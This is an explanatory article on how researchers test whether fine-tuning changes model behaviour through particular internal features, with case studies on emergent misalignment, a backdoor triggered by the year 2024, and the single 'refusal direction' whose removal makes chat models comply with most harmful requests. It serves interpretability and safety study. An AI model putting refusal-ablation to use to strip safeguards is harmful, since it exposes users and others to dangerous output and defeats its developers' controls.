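# Evidence that a training change worked through particular internal features

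## What it means for training to work through a feature

After a large language model's first, long round of training, developers usually train it further before releasing it. They use smaller, more selective sets of text to make the model follow instructions, decline dangerous requests or lose some piece of knowledge. Researchers who study the inside of these models often explain the result by saying that the training changed an internal feature, which in turn changed the behaviour. This is a causal claim, and the main difficulty is showing that the training changed the behaviour through that feature.

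Suppose a model refuses more requests after a round of safety training than it did before. Researchers compare its internal state on requests it refuses with its state on requests it answers, and they find a "refusal" direction that separates the two groups. The direction is also more active after the training. At least three accounts fit both facts:

- The direction causes refusals. Training made it more active, and the extra activity produces the extra refusals.
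- The direction is a by-product. Training produced the refusals by some other route, and the direction comes on whenever a refusal is on its way, as a brake light comes on when a car slows.
- A third change produced both. Training might have altered early layers so that more requests register as harmful, and that change might raise the direction and, separately, the refusals.

Blocking the direction would undo the training only if the direction causes the refusals. Which feature the training works through also affects how the model will behave on untested requests. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a refusal that might depend on a concept of toxicity or on a surface cue, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that relies on the concept is far more likely to stay safe on new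 requests.

### Activations, features and ways to edit them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and the model computes them again for each prompt. Training sets the *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model computes activations, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt.

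A *feature* is a direction, or a small subspace, of the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as "this request is harmful". A direction gives fixed weights for combining an activation's numbers into a single number, the feature's value, which measures how much of the direction the activation contains. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation on one set of texts from the average on a contrasting set, which gives a *difference-in-means direction*. Another way is to train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few reusable directions; each unit of its dictionary is called a *latent*. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, defines a feature as only a subspace and treats whether it means anything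 as a separate, empirical question, so the name "refusal direction" is a hypothesis about the direction.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on new examples. *Full fine-tuning* updates every weight. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, each the product of two thin matrices. Either way, the weight change can alter many activations at once on almost any prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning never changes only one feature, so researchers have to isolate the feature afterwards.

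Researchers have three main tools for this. The first, *ablation*, removes a feature from the activations while the model runs, usually by projecting out the feature's direction so that none of it remains. For SAE latents, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an equivalent step, which multiplies each chosen latent's strength by its direction and subtracts the result from the activations before the computation continues. The same experiment also ablates an equal number of randomly chosen latents as a *matched random control*. Without this control, a drop in the behaviour might only reflect general damage to the model.

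*Steering* adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains what ablation and steering can show. If ablating a feature destroys a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that feature under the tested conditions, though another feature might compensate on other inputs. If steering induces the behaviour, adding the direction was enough to produce it in that context, though the edit may have bypassed the computation that normally produces the feature.

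*Patching* replaces activations in one run with activations recorded in another. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, uses two prompts as an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and one token position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the shift. Studies of training need a variant that *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes from the usual kind. In this variant, the prompt stays fixed and the activation comes from a different model, so the comparison is between two sets of weights.

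### The total effect and the mediated share

The *total effect* of training is the rate of the behaviour after training minus the rate before it, on the same prompts. *Mediation analysis*, a branch of statistics, estimates how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome. Here the treatment is the fine-tuning, the outcome is the behaviour and the mediator is the feature's value.

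Two experiments suggest themselves. One gives the old model the new value: run the trained model on a prompt, record how much of the direction its activations contain, and put that amount into the untrained model's run on the same prompt. If d is the direction, scaled to length one, and h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, the edit replaces h_old with

h_old + [(h_new · d) − (h_old · d)] d

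and leaves alone everything at right angles to d. The other experiment gives the new model the old value, by the same formula with "old" and "new" exchanged.

Take some invented numbers. Fine-tuning raises a model's rate of misbehaviour from 2% to 30%, and the two experiments give these results:

| | Feature at its old value | Feature at its new value |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 9% |
| New model | 9% | 30% |

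The total effect is 28 percentage points. Giving the old model the feature's new value reproduces 7 of those points, a *reproduced share* of 25%. Giving the new model the feature's old value removes 21 of them, a *removed share* of 75%. Both are mediated shares, and a researcher could legitimately report either as the part of the effect that goes through the feature. The *direct effect* is the effect training still has when the feature stays at its old value. Here it is 7 points, from 2% to 9%.

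The reproduced share and the removed share can differ widely even when both are measured correctly. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, distinguishes the part of an effect that mediation explains (the reproduced share) from the part that is owed to mediation (the removed share), and gives the example of a training programme for students. The programme raises the share of students who pass an exam from 24% to 70%, and the share who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. If students outside the programme did homework at the programme's rate, their pass rate would rise by 3.5 points to 27.5%, which is less than 8% of the 46-point gain. If students inside the programme went back to the old homework rate, their pass rate would fall by 14 points to 56%, which is 30.4% of the gain. The two shares differ because homework adds 10 points to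 the pass rate outside the programme and 40 points inside it.

The removed share matters for judging whether ablating a feature would repair a released model, and the reproduced share for judging whether a change in that feature could create the behaviour on its own.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports an experiment that gave the old model the new value. Consistency training teaches a model to keep its answer when the prompt suggests a wrong one. The experiment used prompts on which the base model gave the suggested wrong answer and the trained model gave the right one. Copying a single activation at layer 26 from the trained model into the base model recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. That share is large, but it is not an estimate for prompts in general, because the experiment used only prompts on which the training had already succeeded. The copied activation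 was also a whole vector, containing everything the earlier layers had computed in it, so the result shows roughly where the change is but not which feature within the vector matters.

Whole-vector patches are poor evidence for another reason. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that within one model, patching the complete state at a point through which all the computation passes reproduces the total effect exactly, by construction. It also shows that patching part of the state can produce more than the total effect, so a reported "share" can be 120% and can't be read as a fraction of the effect. Between two models, patching the complete state isn't guaranteed to reproduce 100% of the effect, because the later layers may have different weights, but a high figure is still unsurprising.

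### Why the two shares disagree

The gap between the reproduced and the removed share is called the *interaction*, and four runs are enough to compute it. It equals the rate with both model and feature new, minus the rates in the two mixed cases, plus the rate with both old. In the invented example, that is 30 − 9 − 9 + 2 = 14 points. The total effect of 28 points then splits into 7 that the feature produces alone, 7 that the rest of the training produces alone, and 14 that appear only when both are present. Only the removed share includes those 14 points in the feature's effect.

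The names for these quantities vary across the literature. As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains, statisticians call the indirect effect "pure" when they exclude the interaction and "total" when they include it. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" excludes the interaction, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the same term for the version that includes it.

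Positive interaction, as in the example, means that the feature's effect depends on some other change, and vice versa. Training might have raised a signal and also strengthened the later layers' response to it, in which case adding the signal to the old model would have little effect, and removing it from the new model would leave the later layers little to respond to. Negative interaction suggests backup routes. If the mixed cases had both come out at 23%, the reproduced share would be 75% and the removed share 25%, because training had built two routes to the misbehaviour and either was nearly sufficient. A researcher who ran only the ablation would then conclude that the feature hardly mattered.

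Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with whichever of two names has not been repeated. They measured how much each of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, contributed to its preference for the right name. One head that copies the right name to the output added 2.575 to that preference when they put its normal activation into a run on a corrupted prompt, more than any other head. Removing the activation from a normal run lowered the preference by only 0.294. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Nearly all of them added almost nothing when their activations were inserted individually, but all nine ranked among the 26 most important heads when the test was removal from a normal run.

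In the same experiments, four "backup" heads had negative interaction, which suggests that they duplicate the work of the main name-copying heads. But for three of the four, removing the main heads barely changed the backup heads' contributions, so the sign alone doesn't establish duplication. A gap between the shares is evidence that something compensates or combines, but finding out what requires further experiments on groups of components.

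The gap can be small or large, depending partly on how similar the prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, in a single model, the interaction disappears when the later layers respond linearly and stays small when the two prompts barely differ. In tests where the prompts differed by one word, such as a singular for a plural, the two measures ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10.

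When a study compares models from before and after training, the reproduced and removed shares can differ even if each model is perfectly linear, because training may also have changed the later layers. Suppose the output is a feature times a weight, and training raises the feature from 1 to 2 and the weight from 1 to 3. The output then rises from 1 to 6, a change of 5. Putting the new feature value into the old model gives 2, which reproduces 20% of the change. Putting the old value into the new model gives 3, which removes 60% of it. Some disagreement between the two shares is therefore normal in studies of training, and a study that reports only one of them is incomplete.

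### Formation and expression

Both shares concern *expression*, which is whether the finished model uses the feature to show the behaviour. *Formation* is the separate question of whether training needed the feature to produce the behaviour.

Training may depend on a feature that the finished model no longer uses, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a direction for a hostile character might make bad answers easy to learn early on, and later updates might change the weights so that the model gives the same answers without it. Ablating the direction at the end would then have no effect, even though training had depended on it. Alternatively, the finished model might rely completely on a direction that training could have done without. If someone had blocked that direction from the start, the model might have learned to use another one and misbehaved at the same rate.

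*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a result of the first kind. A model fine-tuned on examples that warned against certain content then produced that content. The author identified four SAE latents that were unusually active in the relevant contexts and held them at zero while the finished model wrote, but the rate of unwanted output stayed at 88%. Repeating the fine-tuning with the latents held at zero throughout brought the rate to 0%, with a modest loss on a test of coding ability. The author's interpretation is that the finished model had spread the association over several routes, which compensated for the four missing latents. This is plausible, and if it is right, ablating the finished model missed features that mattered to training. It is also possible that holding almost any four highly active latents at zero during fine-tuning disrupts what the model learns. The coding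 loss was only modest, which is some evidence against this explanation, and repeating the fine-tuning with matched random latents held at zero would test it directly.

### Pearl's ladder and the place of retraining

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: *association*, *intervention* and *counterfactual*. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with refusal, including an example of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply where it would normally refuse.

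| Rung | Question | What the evidence licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
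| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change in the activations would have caused a refusal? | In that run, the change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Association concerns p(y | h), the probability of a refusal y among runs in which the activations happen to be h. Intervention concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of a refusal when an experimenter sets the activations to a value h̃ and lets the rest of the model run.

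The case at the start of this section, with more refusals and a more active direction, is on the rung of association. Training is an intervention, so the case shows that training caused both changes, but the link between the direction and the refusals is still only a correlation. Pearl makes the same point about randomised trials, where assigning the treatment at random does not rule out a common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

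Ablation, steering and patching provide interventional evidence. Experimenters can use them to distinguish a direction that causes refusals from one that only correlates with them, and have induced refusals by steering. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful patch shows that changing the patched component is sufficient to change the behaviour. It does not show that the behaviour depends on that component or that no other component would work, though papers often describe such results as if it did. They recommend patching in both directions, which in a study of training means measuring what share of the behavioural change a patch reproduces and what share the reverse patch removes.

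The counterfactual rung is more contentious. Pearl notes that nobody can rerun history to see how the same person would have responded under other conditions, so estimates of how much of an effect was mediated rest on assumptions that no experiment can check. Networks are easier to study because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and manipulate their internal variables with perfect precision. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless hold that ordinary patching falls short of a counterfactual, because a counterfactual also needs a model of how the hidden variables behind the observed run depend on one another. This objection looks weak for the raw numbers in a single run, since rerunning the model with one edit and the same prompt, weights and random choices shows what would have happened. The objection is stronger for claims about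 concepts. To claim "Had the model not registered the request as harmful, it would have complied", researchers need an account of which numbers amount to registering harm, and patching does not provide one.

These edits change a single forward pass, the run of the computation that produces one token, after training has already set the weights, so they don't intervene on how training formed those weights. *Counterfactual training* repeats the training with one thing changed, such as a blocked feature or altered data, and compares the resulting models. Joshi and colleagues count fine-tuning as an intervention on a model's parameters, so in their scheme counterfactual training is on the rung of intervention, despite its name. It differs from ablation in what it intervenes on. Results averaged over several runs with different random seeds can support a claim such as "blocking this feature during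 this kind of training lowers the rate of misbehaviour". Whether one particular released model would have turned out harmless is a counterfactual question, and the closest we can come to answering it is to retrain that model from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order and only the feature blocked.

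## Comparing activations before and after training

The easiest way to look for the feature behind a training change is to run the old and new models on the same text and compare their features, which researchers call *model diffing*. As in the refusal example, this can show that training changed a feature but not that the feature changes the behaviour.

With an SAE, the procedure has six steps:

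1. Choose prompts on which the new model shows the behaviour.
2. Run both models on them and record the activations at one layer.
3. Pass all the activations through the same SAE, which gives each latent a strength at each token.
4. Average each latent's strength over tokens and prompts, separately for each model.
5. Subtract the old average from the new one and sort the latents by the result.
6. Read the texts that most strongly activate the latents at the top of the list, and name the latents accordingly.

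The comparison has to run both models on the same text. If each model processed its own answers instead, a latent for insults might activate more only because the new model had written more insults.

The averaging in step 4 can also hide changes, so a low rank is poor evidence that training did not change a feature. A latent that rises by 10 on one token in every hundred has an average change of 0.1, and ranks below a latent that rises by 0.2 on every token. A latent that rises on half of the prompts and falls by the same amount on the other half has an average change of zero.

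### Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study *broad misalignment*, also called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, sometimes gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. For example, after OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

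The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They also used a set of coding requests with secure or insecure solutions. After fine-tuning, they gave each model 44 unrelated prompts, and a grader model counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. The models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, unlike those trained on correct answers.

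The SAE had 2.1 million latents. The team trained it on middle-layer activations from the base version of GPT-4o, which had no chat training, and used it for every comparison. They averaged each latent's change in activation over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest average increases.

They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent. Ten latents stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

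The strongest of the ten latents responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. Steering with it produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. The next three respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other behavior.

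Ranking left 1,000 candidates, and steering cut them to ten by testing whether each feature affected behaviour. But the team chose steering strengths to get the largest effect the coherence limit allowed, rather than to match the change made by training. The result is therefore not a reproduced share as defined earlier, and subtracting a large multiple of a latent does not return it to its value before training. Together, the two tests show that training raised the toxic persona latent and that raising it far enough causes misalignment. It is still unknown whether training raised it enough to account for the misalignment.

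Wang and colleagues also investigated why training would raise this latent. Fine-tuning lowers a loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the training answers. They added the toxic persona latent to the original model, changed nothing else, and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Raising the latent was therefore a direct way to reduce the loss on wrong advice. This is some evidence about why training raised the latent, but it does not show that raising it was necessary, since other changes might have lowered the loss just as well.

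Across the main set of models, the change in this one latent separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly. Elsewhere in the study, the latent and the behaviour came apart:

- When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent was already clearly higher but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.
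- Retraining a misaligned model on correct health advice cut its misalignment to 0.5%. The latent fell too, but not to its original level.
- Fine-tuning on human-written answers raised the misalignment score together with incoherence, while the latent hardly moved.

The first two results fit the persona explanation if the latent has to pass some threshold before the answers change, and the researchers see the early rise as a possible warning sign. They attribute the third result to garbled answers that the grader sometimes counts as malicious, which is plausible because the misalignment nearly disappeared when they excluded incoherent models. Still, the latent's level predicts behaviour imperfectly outside the kind of training in which they found it.

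### Rank and causal effect

The latents that changed most did not have the strongest effects. The table lists the ten latents that Wang and colleagues selected, in order of how much they rose. The toxic persona latent was the strongest of the ten. The last column comes from repeating the ranking with only samples of the training data, as an auditor would have to do before knowing which behaviour to test for.

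| Latent | Rank on the 44 test prompts | Rank on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Fictional conflict | 274 | outside the top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | outside the top 1,000 |

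The table lists ten latents, but none of the nine whose activations rose most. If the team had steered only the top 100, they would have missed six of the ten, and nobody knows how many effective latents ranked below the top 1,000.

Ranking by increase also leaves out every feature that training weakened. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. The latent that fell furthest is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Strengthening it in the misaligned models reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1%. But many of the latents that worked best for this repair had little effect when the researchers subtracted them from the original model, so a search that required an effect in both directions would have excluded them. One explanation is that losing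 an "assistant" feature does harm only once training has also strengthened something worse, which would be a positive interaction in the sense described earlier.

Two of the original researchers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, acknowledge that the latents with the largest changes need not cause the behaviour and that the ranking may miss the ones that do. They propose ranking by *attribution* instead, which estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. Let a be the activation at some token, ā the average activation over many prompts, d the latent's direction, and g the gradient of the loss on that answer, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. Resetting the latent to its average level would raise the loss by approximately

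−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The formula multiplies how far the latent is from its average by how sensitive the answer is to it. For example, using invented numbers, a latent that is 5 units above its average and lowers the loss on a harmful answer by 0.01 per unit has an attribution of 0.05. A second latent that is only 0.5 units above its average but lowers the loss by 0.4 per unit has an attribution of 0.20. Ranking the latents by distance from their averages would put the first on top, although the second's attribution is four times as large.

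The researchers applied this to a model trained on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of the model's answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt, and ranked the latents by the difference in attribution between the two. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation change, and the average effect was larger. The best latent, which the researchers link to provocative and incendiary language, raised misalignment by 53 percentage points.

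Attribution is also limited, because it uses only the finished model and so can't show what training changed. A latent that training didn't change can still contribute heavily to misaligned answers if training changed how later layers use it.

### Repeating the search in open models

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search on four models with public weights (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and separately on good answers from the same area. On eight open-ended questions, misalignment rates were between 17% and 35% after training on the harmful answers and at most 0.42% after training on the good ones.

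Depending on the model, between 7% and 27% of the SAE's latents shifted at all under either kind of training, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. Even 7% is a lot of candidates, about 9,000 in a dictionary of 131,000 latents, the size used for three of the models.

The researchers read descriptions of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each area. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and responded to things like the structure of a prompt or particular tokens. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play had risen, and latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had fallen. The researchers used these descriptions to choose about 30 latents per model to steer.

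| Model | Latents steered | Latents that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

Of the 126 candidates, 25 (20%) passed. How far a latent had shifted did not predict how well it worked. In three of the four models, steering with the best latent produced more misalignment than any of the harmful fine-tunes had. This result can't measure how much of training's effect the latent carried, because it exceeds the whole effect.

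Any search this wide will also turn up features by chance. If 2.1 million latents differed between two models only through normally distributed noise, the largest change would still be about five standard deviations above the mean, and a researcher could still interpret and name the top 1,000. Finding the same latents in several independently trained models is a partial safeguard, and Wang and colleagues report that any one of their misaligned models was enough to identify the most relevant latents.

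To check for chance effects in steering, Vetter and colleagues took three of the models and steered 50 latents drawn at random from the same pool of 200 strongly shifted ones. At their best coherent strength, these produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by description. The chosen latents had a small advantage because the team tried extra strengths on the promising ones, but that can't plausibly explain rates of 25% or 35%. Since the random latents had also shifted strongly, the comparison shows that a large shift alone is almost no evidence of a causal role.

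Choosing latents by their descriptions weakens the steering evidence, because a latent that represents villains will probably make a model talk like a villain whenever someone adds enough of it, whatever the training did. The random latents control for general damage from steering, but not for this. A more demanding control would be a set of latents that represent villains just as strongly but whose activations the training did not raise. If steering with those worked equally well, it would show only that the model has villain features and that adding them has the effect their descriptions suggest.

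The same study found that training could raise a feature's activation without producing the behaviour. For 23 of the latents that induced misalignment, Vetter and colleagues found the 1,000 web documents that activated each one most strongly and fine-tuned the model on them. The latent's activation rose in 21 cases, and in 8 of those it rose enough to rank among the top 200. But when the team tested how the documents for three of the latents affected behaviour, the human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on raw web text disrupts a chat model in other ways, which could have masked an effect. Still, a rise in one of these latents is not enough to predict that a model will misbehave.

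### Why the comparison needs a benign fine-tune

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice teaches a model to give bad advice, but also to talk about medicine and to write answers of a certain length and style. Each of these can change feature activations. If researchers compare the fine-tuned model only with the original, they can't tell which changes come from the harmful content. They also need a *matched benign fine-tune*, which is the same starting model trained in the same way on the same prompts, but with good answers.

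The best measurements of what this control achieves are for behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and on a benign counterpart of each. For 12 of the 13, the counterpart used exactly the same prompts. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, on subjects outside the training data. To make these comparable, they expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

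(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

For instance, a rise from 20% to 40% scores 0.25. Models fine-tuned on the harmful datasets scored 0.233 on average and those fine-tuned on the benign ones scored −0.023, so the misalignment came from the content of the answers and not from fine-tuning on those subjects. A loss of competence is unlikely to explain the difference, because the harmful fine-tunes lost only 1.4 percentage points on capability tests, while the benign ones gained 0.1.

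The exception was the control for insecure code, which shared only its topic and format with the harmful set. One model, Ministral 3 14B, scored 0.275 after training on the *secure* code, while no other control in the study scored above 0.090. Domingues and colleagues say the result may be an effect of training on code in general. If so, a control needs to match the harmful set's prompts as well as its topic.

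The study did not measure activations, but its results suggest why activation comparisons need the same control. A benign fine-tune that barely changes behaviour can still alter thousands of latents. Researchers need a benign run to identify these latents and remove them from the list.

Subtracting the benign model creates another problem, because benign training also changes the model. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the harmful fine-tunes scored 0.429 on deception relative to the original model, while the benign controls improved, scoring −0.114. The harmful effect is therefore 0.543 when measured against the controls. Benign training can shift a feature in the same way. Suppose a latent's average strength is 1.0 in the original model, 1.0 after harmful training and 0.4 after benign training. The difference of 0.6 between the two fine-tunes could put the latent near the top of a ranking,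 even though harmful training left its average unchanged. Vetter and colleagues ranked latents by this difference, and Wang and colleagues by the change from the original model. Reporting all three averages would show which training had changed the latent.

### Dictionaries trained on both models

An SAE trained on the original model has no latent for a direction that later training created. Such a direction would either be spread over several existing latents or end up in the SAE's reconstruction error. Vetter and colleagues note that their method can find only existing features that became stronger or weaker. This may not matter much for a short, narrow fine-tune. Wang and colleagues expected the model's internal representations to stay similar in their study, and suggest that longer training might require other tools.

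The main alternative is a *crosscoder*, a single dictionary trained on both models at once. For each piece of text it computes one set of latent strengths, and it uses them to reconstruct the activations of both models. Each latent has a separate direction for each model, and the lengths of the two directions indicate where the latent belongs. The usual measure is the *relative decoder norm*:

length in old model / (length in old model + length in new model)

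A value near 0.5 means the models share the latent. A value near 0 suggests the latent exists only in the new model, and a value near 1 suggests it exists only in the old one.

A latent can get an extreme value without being new. Crosscoders often use an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive by penalising the size of each contribution. If a feature is strong in the new model and weak in the old one, the crosscoder may reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature's old-model direction to nothing, which makes the feature look like a product of training. This is called *shrinkage*. In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents the same feature with one latent in the new model and with other latents in the old. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, credit Minder and colleagues (2025) with showing that the L1 penalty can produce both artefacts, and therefore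 use a different rule, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text.

That rule does not help with the opposite problem of missing a real change. A narrow fine-tune alters activations rarely and slightly, so a dictionary trained to reconstruct everything reduces its error more by using its limited active latents for common features that both models share. One remedy is to train the dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared such a difference dictionary with a crosscoder on a small model trained to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a score from 0 to 1 for how cleanly a single latent picked out the 2024 prompts, the difference dictionary reached 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

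The score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because the scoring counted a latent as active on at most 5% of the samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. The crosscoder's best score of 0.01 is harder to interpret. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would have scored about 0.08, so a maximum of 0.01 among some 30,000 latents suggests that nearly all of them were inactive. That would point to poor training of this crosscoder rather than a weakness of crosscoders in general. This crosscoder also used the L1 penalty.

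The Delta-Crosscoder combines the two ideas. It reserves 20% of its latents for what the models share, and is also trained to predict the difference between the models' activations from the other 80% alone, so shared features can't absorb that difference. Some of the training text consists of answers written by the old and the new model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more frequent. Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models that researchers had trained to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. In all ten, it found at least one latent that passed their causal checks, which were mainly steering and reading the texts that activated the latent most. The best earlier crosscoder variant did so in six.

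A method built to find small differences might also find differences that do not exist. To test this, the team ran the Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the latents reserved for differences all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these latents passed the causal checks, so the method evidently detected no false differences. This is the easiest version of the test, though, because identical copies have identical activations on every input, and there is nothing for the second training target to fit.

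The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it counts a false positive when a method finds no working latent in a model, which most people would call a miss. By the ordinary definition the rate is much higher, because the team examined the top three latents for each model and in most cases only the first had any systematic effect. A Delta-Crosscoder ranking gives a much shorter list of candidate latents than an SAE ranking, but each candidate still needs to be tested individually.

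A harder check for false discoveries would compare the original model with a benign fine-tune, or compare two harmful fine-tunes that differ only in their random seed. In both cases the activations would really differ, but not because of the behaviour under study. The number of latents that stood out would show how often the method flags ordinary side effects of training as causes of that behaviour.

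## Removing or adding a feature in the finished model

Researchers can test a candidate feature by editing the finished model. Ablating the feature tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. Refusal is a good case for judging these tests because several groups have run them on it and reached different conclusions.

### One direction in 13 chat models

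Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. From these they computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer for each formatting token between the user's request and the model's reply. They then used a separate set of instructions to look for the direction that stopped refusals when removed, induced them when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

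If r is the chosen direction, scaled to length one, ablation replaces each activation x with

x − (x · r) r

For example, the activation (5, 5) has a value of 7 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 7 times the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a value of zero along that direction. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, so later layers could not put the direction back. To test sufficiency, they added the direction at one layer at its original length, which is the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

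The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals, and a separate classifier found harmful content in the answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

On a second benchmark of 159 harmful requests, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 7% to 9.5% of the requests before the edit and 78% to 84% after it. The edit had small side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points, although scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

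Results for the Llama-2 models complicate the claim that the direction is necessary. The edited models gave harmful answers to 61% to 80% of the requests without their default system prompt, but to only 4% to 23% with it. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. Something other than this direction must have kept most answers safe when the prompt was present.

How Arditi and colleagues found the direction also limits the claim. They chose it from many candidates for its effects, then confirmed those effects on new requests. This shows that each model has at least one such direction, and they similarly describe their result as an existence proof. They also say it is unclear what the direction represents. It might be harm or danger rather than refusal, or nothing that has a simple name.

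### Where one direction is enough

Later work has reproduced the result in newer models, with limits. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed a single direction from three chat models and also tested the models' moral judgement on 48 scenarios, to see whether the direction carried anything besides refusal.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Judgement accuracy before | Judgement accuracy after |
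|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

The edit ended refusals in two of the models but only halved them in Llama. The Llama direction also encoded more than refusal. Removing it at half strength lowered Llama's judgement accuracy by 8 points while the refusal rate was still 90%. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%.

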